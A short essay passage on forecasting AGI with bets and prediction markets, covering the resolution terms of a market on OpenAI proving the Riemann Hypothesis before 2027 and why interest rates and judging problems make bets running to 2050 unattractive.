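A bet gives people a reason to care whether their number is right, and it forces them to agree on terms, because the loser will look for a loophole. Few experts who talk about AGI have specified any of the points covered by the terms of *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*, another play-money market. Only proofs made public before 2027 count, and the release date determines which is first. If a proof appears in time but its validity is in doubt, the market stays open until the doubt is resolved. A disproof counts, as does a proof that the question is undecidable.

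However, as with Yudkowsky's bet against Caplan, the terms don't show how likely either side thinks the event is. Bets also work badly for distant dates. Suppose two people each put $100 into a box at the end of 2026, and whoever is right about whether AGI has arrived by the end of 2050 takes the $200. At 5 percent interest, $100 would grow to about $320 over the same period, so even someone who is certain to win should refuse the bet. They could put the stakes in an account that pays interest, but they would still have to agree on who decides, 24 years later, whether AGI is here.
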